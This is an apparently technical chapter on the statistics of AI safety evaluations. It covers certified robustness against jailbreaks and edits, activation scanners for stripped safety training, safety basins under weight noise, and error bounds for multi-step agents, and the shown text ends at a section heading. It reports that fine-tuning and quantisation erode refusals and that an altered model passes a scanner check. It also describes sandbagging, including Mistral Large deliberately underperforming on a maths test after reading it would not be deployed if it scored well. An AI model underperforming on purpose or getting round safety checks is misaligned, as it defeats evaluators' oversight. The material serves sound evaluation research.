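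With 90% of the tokens hidden and a lower limit of 99% on the vote share, six swaps lower the guaranteed share to 52.1% and seven lower it to 46.8%, so the certified radius is six tokens. Even a unanimous vote and unlimited samples would not raise it to seven, because 0.9⁷ is below one half. The radius here is limited by the share of the text that the evaluator can hide before the classifier stops working, rather than by the number of samples, as it is for images.

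Hiding tokens leaves the length of the text unchanged, so this certificate doesn't cover insertions or deletions. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, cover all three kinds of edit by deleting tokens at random. Two texts of different lengths often become identical once enough tokens are gone, which gives the same sort of overlap as hiding them. For two classes, a deletion rate of 90% and the same 99% vote share, their bound works out as follows:

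- **Swapped tokens:** the guaranteed share is 0.99 − (1 − 0.9^d), so the label survives six swaps, as before.
- **Inserted tokens:** the guaranteed share is 0.99 × 0.9^d, which also allows six.
- **Deleted tokens:** the guaranteed share is 1 − 0.01/0.9^d, which allows 37.

Removing text is much less dangerous than adding it, because the classifier has already voted on many copies that lack the removed tokens.

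### What recent certificates for language models cover

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, provided the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the language model on each copy and follows the majority result. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters in the attack string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) write in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this assumption "rarely holds in practice". In their tests on two models with 7 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell steeply as more characters changed but didn't reach zero, and one fitted curve levels off at 1.3%.

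They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. For Llama 2 and one kind of attack, they take k = 6 and ε = 5% from the fitted curve. If each of ten copies of the prompt independently has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, a majority will get one less than once in 100,000 attempts.

The 5% is the weak point because it is an average over many attack strings. If 5% of the strings still worked after nearly every change and the rest never did, the average would be the same, but the vote would fail on 5% of attacks no matter how many copies it used. The curve also comes only from the attacks tested, so the 5% is closer to an observed spread than to a perturbation bound. The new certificate is more realistic than the old one, but it doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

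Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector, a program that labels a prompt as harmful or harmless before the main language model answers it, without making any assumption about attacks. They add noise by replacing tokens with random ones, which gives a radius at least as large as hiding the tokens does. On the harmful prompts of AdvBench, a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 swapped tokens. A detector based on Llama 3 8B averaged 6.41, but only for changes inside a padded region of the prompt. They also describe how to certify the language model's answers, but say this may remain difficult in practice. As with images, certifying a larger radius would require more information about the detector than its vote share.

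*AdaptDel* certifies ordinary text classifiers that rate reviews and recognise spam and unreliable news. They are built on RoBERTa, a comparatively small language model. *AdaptDel* deletes a larger share of long texts than of short ones, since long texts remain recognisable with a smaller share of their tokens. Compared with earlier methods, this raised the average certified radius by more than 50% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts each certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. It takes only four or five extra edits to multiply the count by 10³⁰, because a 200-token text has about 10 million possible single-token swaps with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

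*CluCERT* (2025) certifies predictions against synonym swaps, which are closer to how people reword a sentence. It computes the radius on a filtered version of the input, so the guarantee for the original text depends on the filter treating the altered text the same way. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) addresses combinations of different kinds of change.

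All of these methods multiply the computation a test requires. Huang and colleagues use 4,000 noisy copies per certificate. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual requirement as tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input and describes this as impractical for large models that process both images and text. The 500 prompts of the running example would require 2 million classifications at 4,000 copies each, and 50 million at 100,000.

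### Using a certificate in the running example

The running example has so far assumed a perturbation bound of 1.5 points. Suppose the developer now adds a smoothed safety detector, and the system refuses every prompt that the detector flags. The measured rate of harmful answers is still 6%. The evaluator certifies the flag for 465 of the 500 prompts against any swap of up to two tokens. If the other 35 prompts all count as harmful, the worst-case rate is 7%, so the perturbation bound is 1 point.

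This bound can also be extended to the true rate, because whether a prompt has a certificate is a yes-or-no result and the usual sampling allowance applies. For independent prompts and a rate of 7%, the allowance is 1.88 points, so the reported margin is 10 − 7 − 1.88 = 1.12 points. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which reduces the margin by roughly another 0.1 points.

The finding then has a proven bound instead of an assumed one, but it applies to a much smaller set of perturbations. The original set contained every rewording that leaves the request the same. A paraphrase can easily replace most of the tokens in a prompt, so a radius of two doesn't cover it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this when they call edit distance "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

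A few tokens can also change what a prompt asks for. Chen and colleagues point out that adding a 20-token ending telling the model to refuse and explain the danger can make a harmful request harmless. A detector with a certified radius of 20 would still have to flag the harmless version, so much larger radii are not always desirable for text.

The guarantee has three other limits:

- It holds for the smoothed detector. If the developer deploys the detector without the noise and the vote to save money, the certificates no longer apply.
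- It holds for the prompts that the evaluator certified. The sampling allowance extends the *rate* to similar prompts, but any particular new prompt needs its own certificate.
- It guarantees a stable label, which may still be a wrong one. A detector that consistently overlooks one kind of harmful request can get a large certified radius for its mistake.

### A quantile over inputs

An average radius of 2.02 tokens could mean that nearly every prompt withstands two swaps, or that half of them withstand four and the other half none. An evaluator with a safety threshold needs to know which. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, propose reporting a low quantile instead. For each correctly classified input, they find the largest perturbation size at which the label can't change. Their robustness margin is the size that all but a small share of inputs withstand, usually all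 but 5%. (Unlike the reported margin, it is a distance between inputs.)

Cohen and colleagues' results show how much stricter this is. At a σ of 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of the photographs and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%, about 73% of those it got right. A radius that 95% of the correctly classified photographs reach must be well below 0.5.

The sampling error in this quantile comes from the choice of inputs. Kielhöfer and colleagues estimate it without assuming how the values are distributed. They sort the values from n inputs and use the binomial distribution to find which two positions in the list enclose the true 5% quantile. With 200 inputs, the 95% interval runs from the 5th smallest value to the 17th smallest. Their alternative method assumes the values follow a log-normal distribution. In tests on three networks that recognise handwritten digits,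 the sorting method needed at least 200 inputs to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, and the log-normal method needed about 100.

They found the first method unreliable with fewer than 20 inputs, and the binomial distribution explains why. With 20 inputs, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none is among the weakest 5%, in which case even the smallest value in the list is above the true quantile. This chance falls below 2.5% only at 72 inputs, so a distribution-free 95% interval isn't really available with fewer.

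Kielhöfer and colleagues find each value by exact verification, which doesn't scale to language models. An evaluator could use certified radii instead. Since these are lower limits, the resulting quantile would tend to understate robustness. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) proposes a different measure, "tower robustness", which uses a hypothesis test to assess how likely a model is to withstand a perturbation.

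### A proposed certificate for regulators

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose making this kind of statistical evidence a legal requirement. A public authority would choose the perturbation set and the highest acceptable failure probability, and the developer would have to show that the system's failure rate is below that threshold. They cite, as one reason, earlier work in which small formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%.

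The developer's part has two stages. For each sampled input, the developer applies random perturbations, records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer and fits a normal distribution to these values. The fitted curve gives the probability of a failure near that input. The developer then averages these probabilities over n inputs and adds an allowance from Hoeffding's inequality:

allowance = √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

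Hoeffding's inequality holds for the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, including probabilities, where a bound for counts doesn't apply. Its allowance is wide because the formula doesn't account for how much the quantities vary. In the running example, with 500 prompts and an α of 0.05, the allowance is 5.5 points, compared with 2.05 under the exact binomial bound. The raw margin is only 4 points, so under Hoeffding's inequality the finding would fail even before the evaluator subtracted a perturbation bound. Levy and Perl admit that such bounds are "notoriously conservative" and that developers may have to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough.

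The bound is unusable for very strict thresholds. Levy and Perl suggest the aviation standard of one failure in a billion, with 99% confidence, and note that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give the figure. Even if the estimated average failure probability were zero, the formula would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take about 73,000 years at a million inputs a second. Their case study of an automatic braking system describes the procedure for this threshold but contains no measurements.

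Hoeffding's inequality also accounts only for the error from sampling inputs. If the normal curve gives the wrong probability for each input, the average is wrong too, and adding inputs doesn't correct it. Levy and Perl report that the normal distribution often doesn't fit when the perturbations are random typing errors in text for a language model. In two cases where researchers could check the estimates against an exact count, the estimates were off by 0.17 and 0.10 percentage points. Those errors would be negligible next to a 10% threshold, but 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger than a one-in-a-billion threshold.

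When the normal distribution doesn't fit, Levy and Perl suggest that the developer could choose a similar perturbation set where it does, such as substitutions of similar meaning instead of typing errors. The developer would then certify the system against changes that suit the method, but not against the typing errors that users still make. A regulator who adopted the scheme would have to forbid this, or at least require the developer to list what the certificate leaves out.

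The scheme also covers only random perturbations, since Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks. This is reasonable for a braking system that must handle glare and scratched lenses, but for a threshold on harmful answers, it leaves out people who search for wording that elicits them. A certified radius, by contrast, covers every change within its perturbation set, including those an attacker would choose.

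## Findings about model internals under changed samples, settings and weights

Certificates limit how much a small change to the input can change a model's output. Some evaluators instead look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a text, partly because developers can train a model to refuse well-known test prompts while it still complies with new ones. Findings about activations also depend on a sample of prompts and on rules that somebody chose. Any safety finding may no longer hold if someone changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

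### A separation score from 16 pairs of prompts

Anyone can download a model with public weights, strip out its safety training and publish the result under the original name. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presents a scanner that looks for such changes in under a minute. It tests three concepts, one of which is harmful content, with 16 pairs of prompts for each. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. For each concept, the scanner goes through these steps:

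1. Run the 32 prompts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
2. Subtract the average activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones. The result is a direction.
3. Project every activation onto this direction, which gives one number per prompt.
4. Compute the separation, (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of these numbers for harmful and harmless prompts and σ is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups.
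5. Do this for the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keep the layer with the largest separation.

A separation above 3.5 is a pass, meaning the safety training looks intact. The scanner reports that it found no safety training if the separation is below 2.0.

Messenger scanned 14 models, which gives 42 combinations of model and concept, and bootstrapped each combination by redrawing the 16 pairs 1,000 times. The median width of the 95% intervals was 3.36, almost as large as the pass threshold of 3.5. In 26 of the 42 cases, the interval included the threshold, so another set of 16 pairs could have changed the verdict. The table shows six models' results for harmful content, along with the share of 20 harmful prompts that each model complied with.

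| Model | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, altered to stop refusals | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before safety training | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |

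Messenger recommends reporting the lower limit of the interval instead of the single estimate. For the claim that safety training is intact, this is the same as subtracting the sampling error from the raw margin. The 3B Llama model has a raw margin of 4.87, of which only 0.14 remains. (For the claim that a model has *lost* its safety training, the evaluator needs the upper limit. One uncensored model scored 1.32, but its interval extends to 4.08.)

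Of the seven models sold as safety-trained, only the two Llama models in the table still pass under this rule. They complied with 30% and 57% of the harmful prompts, while Gemma 2 9B fails despite complying with only 5%. The lower limit accounts for sampling error, but it doesn't make the score a better guide to behaviour. More prompt pairs wouldn't help with DarkIdol either, because its separation stays above 4 at every layer Messenger tried.

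Messenger counts the altered Gemma model as caught by a second check, which compares its direction with the original model's. To pass, a model needs a similarity above 0.8 and a change in separation below 20%. But at the original model's best layer, the similarity was 0.83 and the change was about 15%, so the altered model passes.

### Choosing a direction and measuring it on the same prompts

The estimate of 8.37 lies above its interval. Messenger attributes this to the scanner picking the direction that best separates these 16 pairs and then measuring the separation on the same pairs. Part of the score therefore reflects chance differences between the prompts, and picking the best layer adds to this.

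The bias can be large. Suppose a model's activations have the same distribution for harmful and harmless prompts, and vary equally and independently in d directions. The averages of two groups of 16 prompts will still differ slightly in each direction, and the expected separation along the line joining them is about √(2d/16) standard deviations, which reaches 3.5 when d is 98. The actual bias is smaller because real activations vary mostly in a few directions and the two prompts in a pair share most of their words. One model without safety training scored only 0.48, which suggests that the bias in its score was well below 1.

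But this selection bias can't explain why the estimate of 8.37 lies above its interval, because the redraws share the bias whether they keep the original direction, as Messenger's description suggests, or each use a new one. With new directions, the bias is probably stronger, since a redraw contains only about ten different pairs on average. The bias also can't explain why the estimates for the two models without safety training lie *below* their intervals. A more likely cause is some difference between how the scanner computed the estimates and how it computed the redraws, such as the choice of layer. Because the redraws share the selection bias, the whole interval may be too high, so using its lower limit doesn't correct the bias.

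As with the worst of several wordings, the remedy is to choose on one half of the data and measure on the other:

1. Split the 16 pairs into two halves.
2. Use the first half to choose the layer and the direction.
3. Project the second half onto that direction and compute the separation.
4. Swap the halves, repeat and average the two results.

In the example of a model that can't tell the prompts apart, the expected separation is now zero, because the direction is unrelated to the new prompts. However, eight pairs give a less accurate direction, so a real difference will look somewhat smaller. With so few pairs, leaving out one pair at a time and computing the direction from the other 15 would be better. A bootstrap of this procedure has to split the data before resampling, or copies of the same pair will end up on both sides of the split. Messenger mentions such a correction as an improvement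 for later versions, but keeps the current score so that results stay comparable.

The thresholds have the same problem because Messenger set them by looking at the 14 models. When Messenger left out one model at a time and recalculated, the pass threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, and the scanner's verdict matched the omitted model's label in 10 of 14 cases.

### Varying the rules behind a verdict

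Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, test how far a verdict depends on such choices, though their study is not about safety. They ask how T5, a fairly small language model, turns a sentence like "John loves Mary" into a formal description of who loves whom. Their first explanation, called binding, is that the model represents which person has which role and uses this to produce its answer. The second is that the mechanism lies in more distributed geometric patterns.

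The protocol gives each explanation one of four verdicts: unsupported, present but not shown to be used, causally used, or undetermined. Each verdict depends on many numerical rules. For instance, a role signal counts as used only if copying it from one sentence to another changes the output by at least 0.245 more than the strongest control does. The protocol classified binding as causally used and the geometric explanation as unsupported.

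Cao and Wang tested the rules by sorting them into six groups and trying three levels for each group, which gives 3⁶ = 729 settings. They kept the 487 settings that gave the right verdict on every calibration control (a model built to have a known answer). Both main verdicts held in all 487. These are all the compatible settings on their list, but 487 out of 487 can't be interpreted as a probability.

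The bootstrap resamples 96 sets of seven matched sentences, keeping each set whole. In 1,000 redraws, the geometric explanation was judged unsupported 998 times and undetermined twice. For binding, the copied signal had an advantage of 0.337, with a 95% interval of 0.301 to 0.371, so the margin falls from 0.092 to 0.056 at the lower end of the interval. However, 64 of the 96 sets were in the model's training data, so the interval is weak evidence about entirely new sentences. Five separate training runs all gave the same two verdicts, but with so few runs, the exact binomial bound allows the true share of runs giving those verdicts to be as low as 55%. On sentences from another benchmark, binding was judged causally used in two of three runs and undetermined in the third.

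Discarding settings that misjudge known cases is sensible, and the rule for discarding them doesn't use results from the models under test. But the control for "causally used" and the model that receives the main verdict are both T5 models fine-tuned on the full training set. A setting that showed no causal use in one would very probably have shown none in the other, and Cao and Wang would have discarded it. The agreement of all 487 settings on binding was therefore almost guaranteed, and it depends on the assumption that the control really does use binding. The grid adds more support to the negative verdict, because that verdict depends on a search for particular patterns, and the verdicts on the controls don't determine the result of that search. Even so, the calibration excluded the nearest setting that reverses the negative verdict.

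Cao and Wang provide better evidence by testing the protocol on models they engineered to use a known signal, contain it without using it, or lack it. The protocol correctly classified all three runs of each kind. In a separate set of 34 cases with no causal use, it wrongly detected causal use once, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

Each of these checks changes only one thing. A stricter setting and an unlucky resample could together overturn a verdict that holds under either alone. An evaluator could test this by running the bootstrap under every compatible setting and reporting the smallest margin.

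### Random noise in the weights

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the perturbation is a random change to all of a model's weights. Peng and colleagues drew a random direction, scaled it to the size of each layer's weights and moved four open-weight models along it in small steps. At each step they counted how many of 80 harmful prompts each model failed to refuse. Small changes left the models about as safe as before, but beyond some distance the refusals disappeared abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin.

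They summarise its size as the average of 100 minus the attack success rate (in percent), over changes of up to half the size of the weights. The average settles after about three random directions. It has the same drawback as an average certified radius, since a score of 60 could mean perfect safety over 60% of the range and none over the rest, or a 40% attack success rate everywhere. Also, 80 prompts are too few to detect a rise of a few percentage points in the attack success rate, which would be enough to use up a margin like the one in the running example.

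In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of smaller changes to Llama 3 8B Instruct. They added random noise and also quantised the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The table gives the attack success rate according to three graders. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so higher values mean more general damage.

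| Change | Perplexity | HarmBench grader | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weakest weight noise | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Strongest weight noise | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Strongest activation noise | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

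With a few hundred prompts, these rates have standard errors of about 2 points, so the effect of the weakest noise could be partly chance, but the effect of 4-bit weights is too large for chance to explain. If quantisation also doubled the 6% rate in the running example, the result would be 12%, above the 10% threshold. An evaluator who tested the full-precision model would have certified a different model from the quantised one that users receive.

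The choice of grader matters more as damage to the model grows. Under the strongest activation noise, the estimates range from 23% to 63% depending on the grader. A badly damaged model may produce text that contains neither a refusal nor useful harmful content, and a grader that checks only for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack.

Quantisation had little effect on Messenger's scanner. In a related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 4-bit quantisation changed the separation by at most 4.4%. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that a stable activation score is weak evidence of stable behaviour.

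Liu and colleagues found that 100 more steps of safety training lowered the attack success rate on the Llama model with 4-bit weights and activations from 25.7% to 14.7%. The rate fell to 12.3% after a second stage of training that used randomly perturbed weights, but this further drop is small enough to be sampling error.

### When noise raises a capability score

Noise can also make a model look more capable. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, use this effect to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. They expected noise to disrupt the underperformance before it destroyed the ability itself. For each model, they tried 100 noise strengths in five series and divided the best score by the score without noise. The ratio was 1.00 to 1.14 for ordinary models and 1.18 to 10.29 for sandbagging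 ones.

Most of the sandbagging models were instructed or specially trained to answer badly. In one case, Mistral Large came across a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a maths test. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and two noisy versions of it solved all 30.

The best of 500 scores has the same selection bias as the separation score. If every answer were an independent draw with a two-thirds chance of being right, the best of 500 runs would typically get 27 of the 30 problems right, a ratio of 1.35 without any hidden ability. Chance doesn't explain the Mistral result, because real answers vary less than this and, even in the example, a perfect score would turn up in only about 0.3% of searches. But chance could easily explain part of a smaller ratio. The comparison with ordinary models is also uneven because they have less room to improve. A model that already scores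 93% can't reach a ratio above 1.08.

A more serious problem is that noise can also improve models that are not sandbagging. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise from the middle of the range that Tice and colleagues used to Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a larger share of the random changes improved the score on a given task. Gan and Isola doubt that sandbagging explains this, since their method also helped OLMo 3 7B, whose training data are public and contain no sign of intentional sandbagging.

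Some of the improvement under noise came only from fixing the format of answers. In a test on school maths problems, the 50 best of 3,000 noisy copies of a 3-billion-parameter model voted on the answers. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model's answer was right but in the wrong format, and on another 12.3% the vote corrected a wrong answer. A score that rises under noise therefore doesn't establish sandbagging until the evaluator has ruled out format changes and ordinary improvement.

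An evaluator has to retest copies of a model selected for high scores on new questions to find out whether their improvement is real. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tries 300 random changes to the weights, keeps the 20 that score highest on one set of questions, and counts how many still improve the model on a separate set. If a gain on a dangerous task persists in the retest, its cause matters less for a safety threshold, because anyone who has the weights can make the same changes.

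### Why random directions don't bound a chosen one

Someone who wants to remove a model's safety training doesn't change its weights in a random direction. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples undermined the safeguards of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In their own tests, this kind of fine-tuning moved models out of the safety basin.

Random tests miss such directions because there are so many possible directions. Peng and colleagues give the typical overlap (cosine similarity) between two random directions in n dimensions as √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.000009 for a model with 8 billion weights. Suppose refusals fail once the weights have moved a distance c along one harmful direction. An attacker who knows the direction needs a change of length c. A random change would typically have to be about 110,000 times as long to move the weights that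 far along the harmful direction, and much smaller random changes would already ruin the model's ability to write.

Real models surely have more than one harmful direction, so the true ratio is smaller, but testing more random directions is still an inefficient way to find them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measures safety basins with 100 random directions instead of three. This makes the average more precise, but the closest of the 100 to any given harmful direction would still have an overlap of about 0.00003.

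Other studies support these findings. According to *AsFT* (2025), a model can stay safe when its weights move far along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions, but it loses its safety quickly when they move in a harmful direction perpendicular to that line. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, the chance that random noise brings out a behaviour depends on how wide a region of weights produces it. For the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, none of the selected changes held up on new questions in any model. Liu and colleagues also found that 4-bit weights raised the HarmBench rate more than the strongest weight noise did, with far less general damage. Quantisation's rounding errors depend on the weights themselves, so they don't behave like random noise of the same size.

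An evaluator can test chosen changes to an open-weight model's weights by fine-tuning it on harmful examples and reporting how many examples it takes to cross the threshold. This gives an observed spread rather than a bound, because a better attacker might need fewer examples. Quantisation is easier to cover, because the developer knows which compressed versions it will release and can run the full evaluation on each.

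## Agents that act over many steps: adding up per-step noise bounds

When a language model answers a single question, quantising the model or rewording the prompt can change only that one answer. An agent may take fifty actions in a run, and the same perturbation affects every one. Changes too small to notice in a single action can add up to more than the evaluation's margin.

### From one action to the whole run

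An agent chooses each action based on its history, which is everything it has read and done so far in the run. Let π(a | h) be the probability that it takes action a after history h, and π′(a | h) the same probability under the perturbation. The total variation distance between the two is

d(h) = ½ Σ |π(a | h) − π′(a | h)|,

where the sum runs over all possible actions. This is the most that the perturbation can change the probability of any group of actions. For example, if an agent deletes a file with probability 30% and asks its user first with probability 70%, and the perturbation shifts these to 30.1% and 69.9%, the distance is 0.001. A per-step noise bound η is a limit on this distance that holds after every possible history.

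To get from one step to a run of N steps, we replace the perturbed agent with the unperturbed one, one action at a time:

1. Let Q(k) be the probability of a harmful run when the unperturbed agent takes the first k actions and the perturbed agent takes the rest. Q(0) is then the fully perturbed run and Q(N) the unperturbed one.
2. Q(k−1) and Q(k) differ only in which agent takes action k. The histories before that action have the same distribution in both, because the unperturbed agent produced them.
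3. Let v(h, a) be the chance that the run turns out harmful if action a follows history h and the perturbed agent continues from there. For a given history, swapping the agents at step k changes the chance of harm by Σ [π(a | h) − π′(a | h)] v(h, a). Since v lies between 0 and 1, this change is at most d(h), and so at most η.
4. Going from Q(0) to Q(N) takes N swaps, so the probability of a harmful run changes by at most Nη. If the bound differs between steps, the limit is the sum of the separate bounds.

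The same argument works for any other outcome of the run. The steps don't have to be independent, but the environment has to respond in the same way to the same history and action.

Adding up the per-step bounds gives nearly the tightest limit that holds in general. Suppose the unperturbed agent never deletes a database, while the perturbed one does with probability 0.001 at every step. Over 50 steps, the chance of a deletion is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, and the sum is 5%. For most perturbations the sum is too pessimistic, because it allows for every changed action turning a harmless run into a harmful one.

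### How long a run the margin allows

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 400 times and finds 16 harmful runs, a rate of 4%. With a threshold of 10%, the raw margin is 6 points. The one-sided sampling allowance is 1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400), or 1.6 points, which leaves a margin of 4.4 points. With a per-step noise bound of 0.001, each step subtracts another 0.1 points from that margin.

| Steps per run | Perturbation bound (points) | Reported margin (points) |
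| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 5.0 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | −5.6 |

The finding holds for runs of up to 43 steps. With the exact binomial bound, the sampling allowance is 2.0 points, and no margin remains at 40 steps. If the 400 runs are ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the allowance from the normal approximation grows to 2.7 points and the limit drops to 33 steps. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) addresses this problem by separating repeated attempts, tasks and scenarios in the analysis.

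A bound of 0.001 per action is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because a language model writes an action token by token and the per-token bounds add up in the same way. If an action takes 200 tokens, including any written reasoning, the bound per token has to be 0.000005.

The certificates for text don't come close to this. Suppose an agent hides 90% of the tokens in its input at random before choosing each action. Swapping one input token can then change its action probabilities by up to 0.1, because the swapped token stays visible in a tenth of the noisy copies. The bound for a single step would be twice the margin.

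An evaluator interested in a particular perturbation, such as 4-bit weights, can estimate a tighter limit by averaging over real histories instead of taking the worst case over all possible ones. The derivation compares the two agents only at histories produced by the unperturbed agent, so the evaluator can feed that agent's recorded runs token by token to both versions of the model and compute the distance between their next-token probabilities. Adding these distances over each run and averaging over the runs gives an estimate of the limit, which has its own sampling error. This method requires access to the models' probabilities, and the result covers only the perturbation tested. It is also of little use at temperature 0, where the distance at each token is 1 whenever the two versions prefer different tokens.

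Adding the shifts in quadrature would give a much smaller deduction. Fifty independent shifts of 0.1 points, each as likely to lower the harmful rate as to raise it, combine to 0.1 × √50, or 0.7 points. That deduction is too small for quantisation, which changes the weights once and may push every step in the same direction. It is also too small for an attacker's sentence on a web page, which stays in the agent's history for the rest of the run.

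### Errors that feed forward

The sum can't distinguish a run that is slightly off course from one that has gone completely wrong. For a robot, that distinction can matter more than anything else. If its arm is a millimetre out of place, the next movements may shrink the error or enlarge it. Let e(t) be the distance between the perturbed and the unperturbed state at step t. If each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε, then

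e(t+1) ≤ L e(t) + ε.

Starting from no error, the error after T steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹). With an ε of 0.001, this gives:

| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). When L is above 1, old errors grow exponentially. If the state is a number between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, so the bound for an L of 1.1 is useless by step 50. The row for an L of 1 matches the sum of per-step noise bounds because the total variation distance between the two agents' histories follows the same recursion with an L of 1.

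Errors can grow exponentially even when a physical system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies imitation learning, in which a program learns to control a robot by copying an expert's recorded movements. The paper defines a system as incrementally stable if the effect of any disturbance fades at a rate ρ below 1, where ρ plays the role of L. It builds on an earlier proof that errors can still compound exponentially when both the system and the expert controlling it are stable, because the learned controller reacts to its own small deviations and can make them larger.

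For stable systems, they use action chunking, in which the controller plans several movements and carries them out without checking the state in between, so the system's own stability has time to shrink the error. Chunking isn't enough if the system is stable only while the expert controls it. Any method that learns only from recordings of the expert's undisturbed movements will then have errors that grow exponentially in at least one such system. Zhang and colleagues instead add noise to the expert's movements during recording, so that the data include examples of recovering from a deviation.

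They contrast this with discrete settings such as language modelling, where earlier theory found that errors grow polynomially with the length of the run or not at all. Neither 1.1 nor 0.9 is therefore a safe assumption for L in a language-model agent. The main difficulty is that nobody has a good way to measure the distance between two of the agent's states, which consist of text, files and web pages. Deleting "not" from a plan changes three characters and reverses the plan, while a complete rewrite may change nothing that matters. L is also a worst case over all states, and it depends on the environment as well as the model, since a failed software test can lead the agent to fix a mistake but the agent can't take back an email it has sent.

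### Safety margins in reinforcement learning

Another approach is to replace a few actions with random ones and measure how much performance drops, rather than bound small errors at every step. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) did this in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* for programs that learn by trial and error to play the Atari games Pong and Beamrider. Their safety margin is the largest n for which replacing the program's next n actions with random ones lowers its expected score by no more than a stated tolerance. The drop must also stay within that tolerance for every smaller number of random actions.

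Measuring this directly requires many simulations from the same moment in the game, which is too slow during play. Grushin and colleagues therefore estimate it from a quantity they can compute instantly:

1. At each moment, take the gap between the program's ratings of its best and worst available actions. A wide gap suggests that the choice matters.
2. For 1,000 sampled moments, also simulate the loss from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.
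3. For each size of gap and each number of actions, find the loss that 95% of comparable moments stay below.
4. During play, look up the current gap and report the largest number of actions for which this limit is within the tolerance.

The estimates contain error because the simulations stop after a fixed time and use a finite number of random trials, and because the 95% limit comes from a finite sample of moments. Testing only six values of n can also miss a loss at an untested value, for instance if three random actions do more damage than four. On 200 moments held back for testing, the true loss exceeded the limit in 0% to 7% of cases, compared with a target of 5%, depending on the game, the training method and n.

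In Beamrider, one program's margins shrank before it lost. With a tolerance of 1 point of reward, its margin averaged 9.2 actions over the whole game and 2.5 one step before a loss. Of its losses, 47% came at moments when the gap was among the widest 5%, so a human supervisor could have watched just those 5% of decisions and been present for nearly half of the losses. For a program trained with another method, 22% of losses came at such moments.

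Random actions are a weak test of deliberate interference, just as random changes to a model's weights are. The method is also hard to transfer to language models, because a random string of text is usually not an action and the evaluator would have to restore the agent's entire environment hundreds of times. For a software agent in a resettable test environment, though, the evaluator could replace random actions with plausible mistakes and count how many the agent tolerates.

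### Certifying a margin while data arrive

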